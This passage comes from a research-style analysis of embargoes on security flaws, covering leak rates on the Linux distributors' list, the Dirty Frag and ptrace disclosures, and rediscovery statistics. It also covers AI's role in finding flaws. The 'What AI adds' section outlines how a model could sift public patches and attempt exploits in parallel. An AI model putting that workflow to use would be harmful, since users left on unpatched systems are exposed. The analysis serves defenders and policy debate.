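The finder of the uutils flaw disclosed it himself by mistake. The uutils project provides replacements for basic Unix commands, and one of them, stdbuf, could let another user of the same computer tamper with code it was about to run. Funk (2026), in *uutils coreutils 'stdbuf' uses LD_PRELOAD on a world-writable temporary file*, explained that he had criticised this behaviour in a public comment before realising how many distributions it affected, and said he would check before speaking next time.

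The two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind many websites, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in, according to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). On 20 October someone on the forum Hacker News, citing a "reliable source", said an announcement was due two days later. The security firm watchTowr then confirmed the leak (Threat Landscape's *PHP Core RCEs CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 Leak Early* (2026)), and PHP's developers brought the release forward to 21 October. They met that new date, so the embargo would count as kept if judged by it. The counting rule therefore uses the date originally agreed. The PHP Foundation blamed Chainguard, a software security company, for breaking the embargo (Gooding's *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (2026)).

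eMudhra issues the digital certificates that prove a website's identity. The eMudhra report warned that some of the certificates the company uses to issue others had been compromised, so it did not concern an ordinary software flaw. After about 20 hours the participants agreed to "treat the embargo period as over". The log records no reason for this decision or for the early end of the embargo on systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems.

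### From a count to a daily rate

In 2026, 139 reports had a mean embargo of 8.62 days, for a total of about 1,198 embargo-days. Five of these embargoes ended early, a hazard rate of 0.42% a day. If that rate is constant, an embargo has a 6% chance of ending early within 14 days, 31% within 90 days, and 59% within 216 days, the length of the Meltdown and Spectre embargo.

This rate includes the time overdue reports spent waiting after their planned dates. That time shouldn't count, because an embargo can't end early once its planned date has passed. Counting the seven longest reports only up to their planned dates removes 214 embargo-days and raises the rate to 0.51%.

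| Data | Early ends | Embargo-days | Rate per day | Over 14 days | Over 90 days | Over 216 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, as logged | 5 | 1,198 | 0.42% | 6% | 31% | 59% |
| 2026, without the overdue time | 5 | 984 | 0.51% | 7% | 37% | 67% |
| 2025 and 2026, without the overdue time | 6 | 1,533 | 0.39% | 5% | 30% | 57% |

The small number of early ends matters more than the differences between the rows. If early ends happen at random, a count of five gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 11.7 for the true average. For 2026 as logged, that is a rate of 0.14% to 0.97% a day. The chance of an early end would then be 2% to 13% over 14 days and 11% to 58% over 90 days. These ranges are probably too narrow, because they treat the early ends as independent, but the same outsider caused two of them.

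The rate also depends on what counts as an early end. One could exclude the uutils and ptrace reports because the information was already public when they reached the list, and the eMudhra report because it wasn't about a software flaw. That leaves two early ends in 2026, a rate of 0.17%. Keeping those three and adding the two reports that came out only minutes early gives seven, a rate of 0.58%.

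The log doesn't show that embargoes became riskier in 2026. The rate for 2025 is only 0.18%, but it is based on one early end. Even if the true rate had been the same in both years, the chance of at least five of the six early ends falling in 2026 would have been about 30%.

### Early ends came in the first days

A constant rate of early ends fits the log badly. All five early ends in 2026 came within two days of the report reaching the list, although only about a quarter of the year's embargo-days fell in those first two days. If early ends were independent and happened at a constant rate, the chance of all five coming that soon would be about 1 in 700. The systemd embargo lasted longer, just over four days.

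Across both years, the first two days of each embargo account for 413 embargo-days and five early ends, a rate of 1.2% a day. The remaining 1,120 or so embargo-days had one early end, a rate of 0.09% a day. With these two rates instead of one constant rate, the chance of an early end is about 3% over 14 days, 10% over 90 and 19% over 216. These projections are much lower than those in the table, though both use the same data.

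Neither set is a reliable guide to long embargoes. The later rate depends on a single case, and one early end in 1,120 days doesn't rule out a true rate as high as 0.4%. More importantly, the list's rules keep nearly all planned dates within about two weeks, so the log contains no evidence about the third month of an embargo, when an engineer might change jobs or another researcher might look at the same code.

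One reason for the early cluster is that secrecy had often begun to break down before the flaws were reported to the list. The fixes for both Linux flaws were already public, and Funk had probably already posted his comment. The same may be true of the PHP flaws. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit PHP four days before the patches came out (InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026)). That was around 17 October, two days before the report reached the distributors. The attacker may have learned of a flaw from a leak or found it independently.

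The log leaves out the private period before a report reaches the list, because the list's operators can't reliably find out how long it was, as Fiskerstrand's exchange with other members in 2017 showed. Kim, for example, told the kernel's maintainers about Dirty Frag a week before he told the distributors. Including this period for every report would add embargo-days and lower the rate. But if an embargo fails during that period, the flaw may never be reported to the list, and counting such failures would raise the rate. The log doesn't include the Linux flaws that the Zero Day Initiative sent to public mailing lists in October 2026, for instance.

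Silent leaks are missing too, so the log gives only a minimum for how often secrets got out.

### Did list members leak?

Four of the embargoes that ended early have a known or alleged cause, and none of those causes traces back to a list member. SiCk worked from public code, and Funk was the one who found the flaw. Chainguard does not appear on Openwall's 2024 membership page, though it could have joined since. The systemd and eMudhra cases remain unexplained, and a list member could have caused either.

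Over both years, the 21 distributions on linux-distros held secrets for a total of about 32,000 member-days. At CERT/CC's illustrative leak rate of 1 in 90,000 per party per day, that would produce about 0.36 leaks, so a record without any would be unsurprising. If no member leaked, the record rules out, at the 95% level, rates above about 0.8% per member over 90 days. If members caused both of the unexplained early ends, that limit rises to about 1.8%. Both limits are much tighter than the one from the 2008 DNS embargo, which could rule out only rates above about 5%.

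That limit applies to an unusual group. The members have passed an entry test, handle embargoes every week, and have agreed to investigate their own leaks. They also usually learn of a flaw when a fix exists and publication is days away. A vendor handling its first embargo, with months to wait and no fix yet, could easily be several times more likely to leak.

The log is less useful for deciding whether telling more parties causes more embargoes to end early, because nearly every report goes to the same 21 or 25 distributions. Measuring the effect of group size would require the number of other people who knew about each flaw, which the log doesn't include. In the PHP case, the group that knew was clearly larger than the list's membership. "We were all supposed to wait until Thursday," wrote watchTowr, which is not on Openwall's membership page either. Of the embargoes that ended early, PHP's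 is therefore the one in which a large group is most likely to have mattered, but nobody has published how many people knew.

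## Reading the flaw from its fix

Two Linux embargoes on the distributors' list ended early in 2026, and in both cases the fix was already public. This is usual for Linux, whose developers review and merge code in the open.

Someone who fixes a bug in the Linux kernel emails the change to a public mailing list for the affected part of the kernel, where other developers comment on it. The maintainer of that part then adds it to a public code repository. Linus Torvalds merges it into the main version of Linux, and other maintainers copy it into the older versions they still support. Security fixes normally take the same path, with descriptions that don't identify them as security fixes.

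Distributors come last, and many ship an older kernel with their own changes, so they may have to adapt a fix before they can use it. When the ptrace flaw became public in May 2026, Sam James of the Gentoo distribution noted that the fix applied unchanged to versions back to about 6.6, but that 6.1 needed a small adjustment and 5.10 needed another change applied first. A distributor then has to build the kernel, test it and send it to users, who have to restart their machines. Meanwhile, an attacker can start work as soon as the fix appears.

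In the earlier formula, *f* is the daily rate at which outsiders infer a flaw from its fix. It is zero until somebody publishes the fix, and then it depends on who reads it.

### How an unlabelled fix gives itself away

As in the image library example, a new line of code that rejects some kind of input shows that the old code accepted it. Most such changes fix harmless bugs, so the hard part is picking out the few that fix security flaws.

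Circumstances sometimes make a security fix easier to recognize. The patches that exposed Meltdown stood out because developers were hurrying a large change into Linux. A small fix merged at the normal pace doesn't stand out in that way, but the flaw it corrects may resemble one that was just made public. On 29 April 2026 the security firm Theori published Copy Fail, a flaw that let any ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it. According to Recorded Future News, Theori also said that its scans had found more flaws in the same area, which were still private. Anyone reading kernel changes the following week knew what kind of mistake to look for and roughly where.

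An expert's remark narrows the search further. Brad Spengler, who develops grsecurity, a hardened version of the Linux kernel, commented publicly on the fixes for both flaws whose embargoes ended ahead of schedule in May 2026. In each case someone else published a working attack soon afterwards.

Without such a cue, a fix can go unnoticed for a long time. Theori reported Copy Fail on 23 March, and the fix entered the main version of Linux on 1 April, according to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag* (2026). The fix was public for 28 days before Theori's announcement. After reporting the ptrace flaw, Qualys learned that Jann Horn, the Google researcher who reported Meltdown, had proposed a patch for the same problem on a public list in October 2020. The flaw remained in Linux for more than five years after that.

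The table shows how long some fixes were public before the flaws themselves were made public. For the Linux flaws, the count starts on the day the fix entered a public repository, although drafts may have been on mailing lists earlier.

| Flaw | Days the fix was readable | How the flaw became public |
|---|---|---|
| KRACK, OpenBSD's patch (2017) | 47 | Publication on the planned date |
| Copy Fail (2026) | 28 | Theori's announcement |
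| Meltdown (2018) | 16 | Inference from the fix |
| Dirty Frag, first of two flaws (2026) | 2 | Inference from the fix |
| ptrace flaw (2026) | Less than 1 | Inference from the fix |

That is three inferences in about 94 days, or 3% a day, roughly seven times the overall rate in the distributors' log. This rate is certainly too high for fixes in general, because the table covers well-known cases, three of which are well known because somebody read the fix. The table also leaves out the eight embargoes in 2025 that held even though the fix or a discussion of the bug was already public.

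### Dirty Frag

Copy Fail prompted Hyunwoo Kim, an independent researcher, to look for similar mistakes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*. He found two in the kernel's networking code. One was in ESP, part of a system for encrypting network traffic, and the other was in RxRPC, which supports the AFS network file system. Together, they gave an ordinary user full control of most Linux machines.

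Kim reported the flaws to the kernel's security team on 29 and 30 April and sent patches to the networking developers' public mailing list. On 5 May Steffen Klassert's fix for the ESP flaw entered the developers' public repository. Spengler then said publicly that the change belonged to the same class as Copy Fail. An outsider known as SiCk read the fix, recognised the mistake it corrected and built a working attack. In the notes published with the attack, SiCk credited Spengler's remark, along with Kim and Klassert.

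Kim told the distributors about both flaws at 15:01 UTC on 7 May, according to Openwall's log. They agreed to keep the flaws secret for five days, until 12 May. They also agreed that Kim would publish his own exploit if a third party published one first, according to his timeline, which a commenter quoted in flipped's forum thread *Dirtyfrag*. SiCk published the same day, under the name Copy Fail 2. Kim's full description appeared on oss-security at 18:59, less than four hours after he had told the distributors.

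The distributors had no time to prepare. AlmaLinux offered test kernels that day and finished updates on 8 May. Ubuntu had published patches by then, but SUSE, Debian, Fedora and Amazon were still working on theirs. The RxRPC flaw was not fixed in the main version of Linux until 10 May. Users could protect themselves by switching off three kernel components, if they could do without AFS and that form of encryption. On 8 May Microsoft reported a small number of attacks that might have used either Dirty Frag or Copy Fail.

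### Whether anyone broke the embargo

Kim wrote in his published notes that the embargo had "been broken". iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* quotes SiCk's objection: "I cannot break an embargo which I never entered into". SiCk was right, but the embargo still ended early. Sam James thanked SiCk for clearing up the confusion and added that the episode showed how quickly people were now turning fixes into exploits.

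There was also arguably little left to keep secret. The distributors' list allowed Kim his five days only because it exempts the kernel from its rule on public fixes. But the fix SiCk read was only for the ESP flaw. Kim's patch for RxRPC had been on a public mailing list for eight days, and nobody had published an attack based on it. Kim disclosed that flaw himself, at the distributors' request, three days before its fix was merged.

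Commenters in the forum thread disagreed about whether Kim needed to release a working exploit. Some thought the existence of one exploit was no reason to publish another. Others replied that attackers could now easily write their own, and that administrators need an exploit to check that their protections work. The second group was probably right in this case, because much of the damage was done before Kim published. In his write-up, Kim treats neither flaw as reliable alone, but SiCk told iTnews that the ESP flaw by itself had given full control of Ubuntu, Debian and Arch systems.

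Qualys handled the ptrace flaw differently a week later. When SiCk's two exploits appeared, Qualys posted only a short notice. It held back its own four exploits while the distributors prepared updates, and published its full advisory on 20 May, as originally planned. The flaw was already public, but the delay probably kept some methods of attack private for a few days. Qualys's decision was also easier than Kim's, because the only flaw it had to describe already had a merged fix.

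On 13 May a group called V12 published an attack on Fragnesia, a flaw related to Dirty Frag. Kim concluded that Dirty Frag's first fix, the ESP fix of 5 May, had accidentally made the attack possible. But V12's notes also listed older versions as vulnerable, and Jan Schaumann asked on oss-security which account was right. He also objected that V12 had apparently warned neither the kernel developers nor the distributors, and seemed to be promoting an AI service for finding flaws.

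By 21 May Kim and several maintainers had merged the fifth version of a patch that covered four more variants, and Kim expected others in the same code. A published fix can therefore lead outsiders to nearby flaws as well as the one it repairs, so releasing a narrow fix early is risky even if nobody works out the original flaw.

### What AI adds

SiCk told iTnews that AI played no part in finding the ESP flaw. A skilled person could therefore turn a public fix into an attack within two days, even without AI. AI could let many more people do this, and for every fix instead of only the few that an expert points out.

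There is good evidence that AI models can handle parts of the work. Sultan Alsawaf, an engineer at the Linux company CIQ, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to find one of the later Dirty Frag variants and write the exploit. His colleague Solar Designer reported that Alsawaf did this without the special access Anthropic gives security researchers. V12 published a very similar variant a day later. Solar Designer suspected that V12 had started from Alsawaf's public message, but got no reply when he asked.

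Maine and Dang (2026), in *An Apple Kernel Bug, Brought to You by Microsoft*, describe using Claude to analyse and reproduce a flaw that Apple had fixed in macOS 26.4. Unlike Linux developers, Apple doesn't publish each change, so outsiders compare the finished software before and after an update, as researchers have done by hand for many years. Outsiders can still find a fix this way, though it is harder to read without the source code.

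Neither case was a controlled experiment, and two successes aren't enough to estimate a success rate, a typical time or a typical cost. Maine and Dang were studying a flaw that already had a CVE entry, and Alsawaf was working on code that had been in the news for a week, so they all knew where to look. An outsider trying to end an embargo first has to find the fix among many changes that have nothing to do with security. Both cases also date from spring 2026, so later models can probably do more.

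An experiment that measured the danger to embargoes would have to include the search for security fixes among ordinary changes. It would give a model many unlabelled changes, most of them unrelated to security, and record how many fixes the model identified, how many false alarms it raised, and how often it could then build a working exploit. The changes would have to be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model might recall the published flaw instead of inferring it from the fix.

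False alarms may matter less if a model can also test its suspicions. Suppose that 1,000 changes include 10 serious security fixes, and a model spots nine of them but also flags 5% of the harmless changes. Its list would have about 59 suspects, including the nine real fixes. A person who needs a day to check each one would take nearly 12 working weeks, by which time most embargoes would be over. If the model can also attempt an exploit for each suspect, and run all the attempts at once, checking the whole list might take a day. A working exploit proves that the suspicion was right, so the outsider can ignore the failures. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the ability to try many exploits at once could matter more than reading the changes accurately.

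The first step can be simple. InfoQ reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found five Linux flaws with a script that ran Claude Code on each source file in turn. A similar script could run on each day's changes.

The distributors' log doesn't yet show this happening on a large scale. After the ptrace flaw, the list received 12 more Linux reports up to October 2026, and none of those embargoes ended early. If each embargo had a one-in-five chance of ending early, the chance of all 12 holding would be only about 7%. But the log rarely gives the date of the first public fix, so it is unclear how many of the 12 flaws outsiders could have inferred. It also doesn't include any attacker who read a fix and kept quiet.

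### Merging at once or warning distributors first

Many kernel developers think a finished fix should be merged immediately, because every day of waiting leaves all users vulnerable. They leave the announcement to others. In 2022 Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, confirmed that the kernel's security team sets no rules for people who report flaws to it. Once the fix is in Torvalds' version, the person who reported the flaw may disclose it, wait, or say nothing.

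This clashed with the rules of the distributors' list, which set a deadline and require an announcement. In the same discussion, Vegard Nossum of Oracle quoted a compromise that Kroah-Hartman had proposed, under which a public fix would end an embargo only if the change, or the conversation around it, revealed the security problem. By that rule, the ESP flaw would have counted as public as soon as Spengler compared its fix to Copy Fail.

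The argument sharpened in 2023, when Kroah-Hartman complained that the list imposed arbitrary deadlines and caused security problems to be disclosed early. *Kernel security reporting for distributions* (Edge, 2023) reports that Torvalds disliked a rule that made finders publish any exploit they had shared with the list. The kernel's documentation told people never to contact the list before talking to the kernel's own security team.

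Jiri Kosina, a kernel developer at SUSE, agreed with much of this but warned that distributors would miss many fixes if nobody told them which ones mattered. Kroah-Hartman answered that distributors should take every stable release instead of picking out fixes. He cited data from Google's security team showing that, for two years running, these releases had fixed 99% of known security issues before anyone recognized them as such. Kosina replied that this would not work for SUSE, whose customers need to know whether a particular flaw is fixed in the kernel they run. He added that companies such as SUSE and Red Hat pay many of the engineers who write the kernel.

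Kroah-Hartman's figure is a good argument for installing stable releases, but it doesn't cover the days between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' machines. He said that Android follows the stable releases and accounts for most Linux use, but that its users wait four to six months for fixes. His advice wouldn't have helped with Dirty Frag either. On 7 May Kim's notes still listed the newest version of Linux as vulnerable to both flaws, so even someone who installed every release immediately was exposed to SiCk's attack.

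Nossum suggested a private list for distributors, run by the kernel's security team. Kroah-Hartman thought some countries would consider it illegal unless it admitted every major user of Linux, including government agencies, and few secrets would stay secret on a list that large. The team's position had not changed by 2026. *For Linux kernel vulnerabilities, there is no heads-up to distributions*, a forum thread, quotes a message sent to oss-security on 1 May: "we are NOT allowed to notify anyone about anything".

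The kernel's documentation changed again in October 2023, after the distributors' list had relaxed its rules to suit the kernel. Under the new text, which Willy Tarreau wrote, finders were not to contact the list until the maintainers of the affected code had accepted a fix. He explained that the kernel's security team counts an embargo from the day a fix is available, while the distributors' list counts from the first message, whether or not there is a fix. A finder who wrote to both at once could reach the list's 14-day limit before distributors had a fix to ship.

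The rule solves that problem but leaves distributors less time. If maintainers publish a fix as soon as they accept it, outsiders can already read it when distributors hear of the flaw. That happened with both Dirty Frag's ESP flaw and the ptrace flaw. If Kim had told the list on 29 April, the 14-day limit would have fallen on 13 May, three days after the second fix was merged. SiCk could still have published on 7 May, but distributors would have had eight days to work on updates instead of four hours.

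Copy Fail shows a different weakness. The kernel's security team doesn't warn distributors, and the finder doesn't have to. Openwall's log contains no report of Copy Fail, and the major distributions began shipping fixes only after Theori's announcement, four weeks after the fix was merged. Help Net Security reported that the US agency CISA had added Copy Fail to its catalogue of exploited flaws by 1 May. The four weeks of secrecy did little for the distributors' users because the distributors, who could have prepared updates, hadn't been told about the flaw. Kosina had predicted this kind of failure, and it is probably the strongest evidence for the distributors' side.

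Finders and maintainers can sometimes avoid the gap by publishing the fix and the announcement together. In February 2026 someone reported several flaws in AppArmor, a security component of Linux, to the distributors' list. The participants planned to announce the flaws on the day the patches appeared in Torvalds' version. That day slipped from 3 March to 10 March and then again, and the embargo ended on 12 March, a few hours past the 14-day limit. The distributors had two weeks to prepare, but the arrangement depended on maintainers being willing to time the merge, and it left the flaws unfixed while everyone waited.

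Linux already develops fixes for hardware flaws in private. Doing the same for other flaws would hide the fixes from people like SiCk for longer, but it would also exclude outside reviewers, and Dirty Frag's patches needed repeated correction even with public review. The kernel's developers have taken the opposite approach to flaws that AI finds. *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026) describes new reporting rules that send these flaws through the public process with no embargo.

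## How often two parties find the same flaw

The kernel developers refuse embargoes on AI-found flaws because, in their experience, several people tend to find the same flaw at about the same time. Every embargo carries that risk, even when a single vendor tells no other company and develops the fix in private. In that case, *r*, the rate of independent discovery, is the only one of the three rates in the earlier formula that matters much, and secrecy doesn't lower it.

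A second discovery doesn't always end the secrecy. The Graz team that independently found Meltdown waited for the planned disclosure date, while the second report of Heartbleed led OpenSSL to publish within hours. A criminal who finds a flaw may use it and tell nobody. How often a second party finds a flaw is therefore a separate question from how often that discovery makes it public.

In 2017 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, measured how often other people disclosed flaws held in a private stockpile. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) measured how often two parties reported the same flaw to a vendor. Both studies predate AI systems that can find flaws by themselves, so they give a baseline for judging the reports of 2026.

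### RAND's private stock

RAND studied 207 flaws from 2002 to 2016 that it got from a private group that researches flaws. They were zero-days, meaning the vendor didn't know about them when the group found them. RAND considered them fairly typical of what a capable government might hold. About 60% were in closed-source software, mostly Microsoft's. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a talk about the study, Lillian Ablon defined the collision rate as the percentage of flaws that others independently discover and disclose in a given period.

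Within a year, others had found and published about 5.7% of the stockpiled zero-days, according to FCW's *Should the U.S. stockpile zero days?* (2017). The share was under 1% after 90 days. After 14 years, the longest period in the data, it was only 40%, CyberScoop reported.

At a constant 5.7% a year, the share after 14 years would have been 56%. The actual share was lower, as would happen if some flaws were much easier to find than others, because outsiders would find the easy ones early and leave the hard ones. But RAND found no characteristic that indicated whether a flaw would stay secret for a long or a short time, so a vendor could not use the study to decide which flaws were safe to hold.

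The result mattered to a debate about whether governments should keep flaws for spying or report them to vendors. If rivals rarely find the same flaw, reporting it protects fewer people. RAND also estimated that a zero-day stays out of public view for 6.9 years on average, as quoted in the security firm Flashpoint's response to the study. Brown of Exodus, a company that had supplied a Firefox exploit to a law enforcement customer, disagreed. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown put the average closer to one year and the maximum at three. At a constant rate, an average of one year would mean that 22% of flaws became useless or public within 90 days. Brown spoke from experience and gave no data, but a company that supplies exploits has good reason to notice when they stop working.

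The sample was also small. Herr and colleagues noted that RAND had accurate dates for only 61% of its flaws, so any analysis involving time could use only about 127, and 5.7% of those is about seven flaws.

### Duplicate reports in bug databases

Herr and colleagues collected a much larger set of serious flaws from the records of two browsers, a phone operating system and OpenSSL, and looked for those that two different parties had reported.

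| Software | Period | Flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Earlier estimates were lower. In 2005, Andy Ozment used the credits in Microsoft's security bulletins to estimate a rate of just under 8%, and a 2013 study of Chrome found a rate of 4.6%.

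In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of second reports of the same flaw arrived within a month of the original, and in Chrome the largest group arrived within a week. After three months, a second party had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android flaws. Among flaws with duplicate reports, about 20% in Chrome and about 30% in Firefox and Android had more than one duplicate, and one flaw in the set had 11.

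These are the corrected figures. In the first version, Herr and colleagues relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's database, many of which marked bugs reported twice by the same person or by ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system. After checking by hand, they lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. They had also estimated that up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year might be flaws that the US government held and outsiders rediscovered. They withdrew this estimate because nobody outside the government knew how its flaws compared with those in public databases.

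The corrected count still includes flaws found by both ClusterFuzz and an outsider. Including them is reasonable when measuring how easy flaws are to find, since an attacker can run similar tools. But when the second finder is the vendor's own testing system, the discovery doesn't put the secret at greater risk.

Other features of the method make the count too low. Once a fix is public, hardly anyone reports the flaw again, so the count for that flaw stops. Someone connected with OpenSSL told the researchers that open-source projects could publish a fix after only seven days. Suppose that each flaw reported in two products has a 0.2% chance per day of being found by someone else. If one vendor publishes fixes after seven days and the other after 90, the first will record duplicates for 1.4% of its flaws and the second for 16.5%. Some of the difference between OpenSSL and Android may therefore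 reflect how quickly they publish fixes. OpenSSL's records were also incomplete. They credited only Google's Neel Mehta with finding Heartbleed, so the data missed the best-known double discovery in the project's history.

The same effect reduces the number of late second reports. Few arrive after the first three months, but by then vendors have fixed many of the flaws, and nobody is still reporting those. The records don't show whether outsiders had stopped finding the unfixed flaws, so a flaw that goes three months without a second report isn't necessarily safe.

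### Why the two estimates differ

Herr and colleagues rejected RAND's conclusion that the yearly rediscovery rate was as low as 6%, and especially its figure of under 1% for 90 days. They attributed much of the difference between the two studies' estimates to the data. The flaws in RAND's data resembled those a government would choose for its own operations, while Herr's data covered any flaw serious enough to report in widely studied open-source software. RAND had warned against applying its results to other kinds of flaw.

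Another part of the gap probably comes from what each group counted. Suppose a second researcher finds one of RAND's flaws on day 10 and reports it to the vendor, which publishes a fix on day 100. Herr and colleagues would count a second discovery on day 10, but RAND would count nothing until day 100. RAND's 90-day figure is therefore low partly because it leaves out flaws that others had found but were still keeping under embargo. It is a poor estimate of how many people know about a flaw, though it comes closer to measuring how often a discovery makes the flaw public.

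The table converts RAND's one-year figure and the three-month figures for Chrome and Android to daily rates, then applies them to embargoes of different lengths. It assumes the rates are constant.

| Basis | Rate per day | Over 14 days | Over 90 days | Over 216 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND: another party makes the flaw public | 0.016% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 3% |
| Chrome: another party reports it to the vendor | 0.11% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 21% |
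| Android: another party reports it to the vendor | 0.25% | 3.4% | 20% | 42% |

Even at the highest of these rates, a second party is unlikely to find the same flaw during a two-week embargo, but the chance rises to nearly 50% over an embargo as long as Meltdown's.

### Duplicates in 2026

By spring 2026 the Linux kernel's security team was often receiving more than one report of the same flaw. On 6 May Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation*, a thread on the kernel developers' mailing list, that the number of duplicates had "exploded" in recent weeks, with up to three reports of one issue within two days. Two days later Tarreau added that the team had seen about one duplicate a day over the previous week. Greg Kroah-Hartman had the same impression of the past two months.

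Tarreau didn't give the total number of reports, so his figures can't be turned into a rate. One duplicate a day would be 20% of five daily reports, about the same as Android's share a decade earlier, but 2% of 50. The Chrome and Android records also already included flaws reported three times. The speed of the duplicates Tarreau described is more striking, because in the Android data only 20 of the 77 first duplicates came in the same month as the original.

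Tarreau was writing about the week after Theori published Copy Fail, so some of the duplicates may have come from people who had read the announcement and were looking for similar mistakes. Herr and colleagues noted in 2017 that when well-known researchers publish several flaws in one product, others learn that it is a good place to look, so their discoveries are no longer strictly independent.

Tarreau had also asked a model on his own computer to look for one class of bug throughout the kernel's networking code, and it found a recently published bug without any hint about it. However, this was a single trial, and he had chosen the class of bug and the part of the kernel to search.

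OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a much larger sample from a run in November: 948 kernel flaws that could give an ordinary user more control of a machine. People were already publicly discussing a third of them, or about 316, according to *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

This figure isn't comparable with the 2017 rates because it describes the overlap at one moment, not how many flaws a second party finds in a given period. It may also overstate how many flaws others knew about. Kernel developers discuss ordinary bugs in public every day, and someone can describe a crash or propose a patch without recognising a security flaw. A public patch can also go unnoticed for years, as Jann Horn's did for the ptrace flaw. But the figure leaves out anyone who knew about a flaw and hadn't discussed it in public.

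The other two thirds of the flaws OpenAI found, 632 in all, were apparently not under public discussion, even after months in which many people had used AI to search the kernel. OpenAI also found that stronger models find more flaws, so some of the 632 may have been beyond the tools most people were using. That would support the view that AI-found flaws vary widely in how soon somebody else will find them.

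### Small models and Anthropic's showcase bugs

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model that had found thousands of unknown flaws. If only Mythos could find them, restricting access would also limit independent discovery. The security company Aisle tested whether cheaper models could recognise the flaws Anthropic described. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Aisle's Stanislav Fort, reports the results for two of those flaws.

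The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing code of the FreeBSD operating system. It let an attacker take complete control of a machine remotely, without logging in. The code copied data into a space that was too small for it. All eight models found the mistake, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD's network code was much harder. A model had to recognize that two comparisons could both succeed when very large numbers wrapped around, then trace the consequences through several more steps. Only one of the eight models worked out the whole chain. Another, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw well, rated the OpenBSD code as robust.

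These results don't show that eight cheap models could have found the FreeBSD flaw unaided. Aisle gave each model the faulty function and explained that it handled network data, including a length that the sender controlled. Someone searching the whole operating system would first have to find that function in a huge amount of code. Fort acknowledges that the tests did not cover this step, but argues that a well-designed system can narrow the search before a model analyzes the code. Aisle builds such a system, so it has a commercial interest in that argument, but it also reports finding more than 180 confirmed flaws in over 30 projects. It achieved its best results with models from companies other than Anthropic.

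A reader then gave one of the models the corrected FreeBSD code, and the model still called it vulnerable. Aisle ran six models three times each on both the old and the corrected code. All six found the flaw in the old code every time, but only one recognised the corrected code as safe in all three runs. Three models reported a flaw in the corrected code every time. Anyone relying on those models would have to check a great many false alarms, and the original score of eight out of eight is little evidence that the models can tell vulnerable code from corrected code. The score still has some value, because most of the models also correctly calculated how much space the old code had left.

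Aisle's test is more relevant to someone reading a published fix than to someone searching from scratch, because a fix identifies the function, as Aisle did for the models. The contrast between the two flaws is more useful for understanding independent discovery. If eight searchers used these models, all eight might report the FreeBSD flaw but only one the OpenBSD flaw.

### Torvalds and Tarreau on secrecy

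Tarreau had started the mailing list thread on 3 May by proposing a definition of which bugs belonged on the kernel's private security list. Three days later Linus Torvalds replied that the developers should go further and treat every security bug found by AI as public. He argued that a bug somebody finds with more or less standard AI tools is "pretty much by definition" not secret. He exempted discoveries that took special hardware or a government-scale effort. He also thought that private handling made bugs harder to fix, and that a private list was justified only if outsiders didn't know about the bugs on it.

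Tarreau agreed with almost all of this, but called the claim about secrecy "only 99.9% true". He had used such tools himself and found that the result depended heavily on how a person worked with them, and even more on luck. He wanted an exception for a reporter who had guided a model through an unusual search and could be fairly confident that nobody else had repeated it. But he admitted that most reporters already wrongly believed they had done something exceptional, and he couldn't think how to word the exception.

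Kroah-Hartman gave another reason for siding with Torvalds: AI companies, he said, feed their models' output back into later models, or at least monitor it, so a discovery made with AI is already known to others. Feeding output into later models can't explain reports that arrive two days apart, because a model doesn't learn from another user's session that quickly. The company that runs a model may be able to see its customers' findings, but that doesn't make them public.

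Joshua Peisach (2026) disagreed in *Documentation*, arguing that a bug anyone could find is public only in theory, because people still have to look for it. Announcing it, Peisach wrote, draws a large audience's attention to something few people knew about. Tarreau replied that looking no longer took much effort, because if one model had found a bug, another person could also find it with a model and might already be exploiting it.

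Peisach's distinction is sound, but its importance depends on how soon someone else is likely to find the same flaw. A month of secrecy is unrealistic if that is likely to happen tomorrow. But if it is a year away, publication gives attackers information they would not otherwise have while defenders write and install a fix.

### The kernel's rule

*Security bugs*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, largely adopts Torvalds's position. Anyone who used AI assistance to identify a bug "must treat it as public", even with good reasons to think that nobody else knows about it. The stated reason is that several researchers regularly find such bugs at once, often on the same day. Developers may hold back the fix for an undisclosed bug for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, but they release fixes for publicly known bugs immediately, so a bug found with AI assistance gets no embargo.

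The rule has no exception like Tarreau's, and it is broader than Torvalds's argument, which covered only standard tools. As written, it applies equally to someone who ran a public model for ten minutes and someone who spent months directing a model that few others can use. It also relies on reporters' honesty, since a reporter who wants private handling can choose not to mention AI.

Although the report is public, the reporter must not publicly share a reproducer, which is code or instructions that trigger the bug. The reporter should mention that one exists so that maintainers can ask for it. Tarreau hoped this would slow unskilled attackers, who in his view did the most damage. The protection may not last long, because an attacker could ask an AI model to write a reproducer from the public description. The same documentation acknowledges that AI tools can often generate them.

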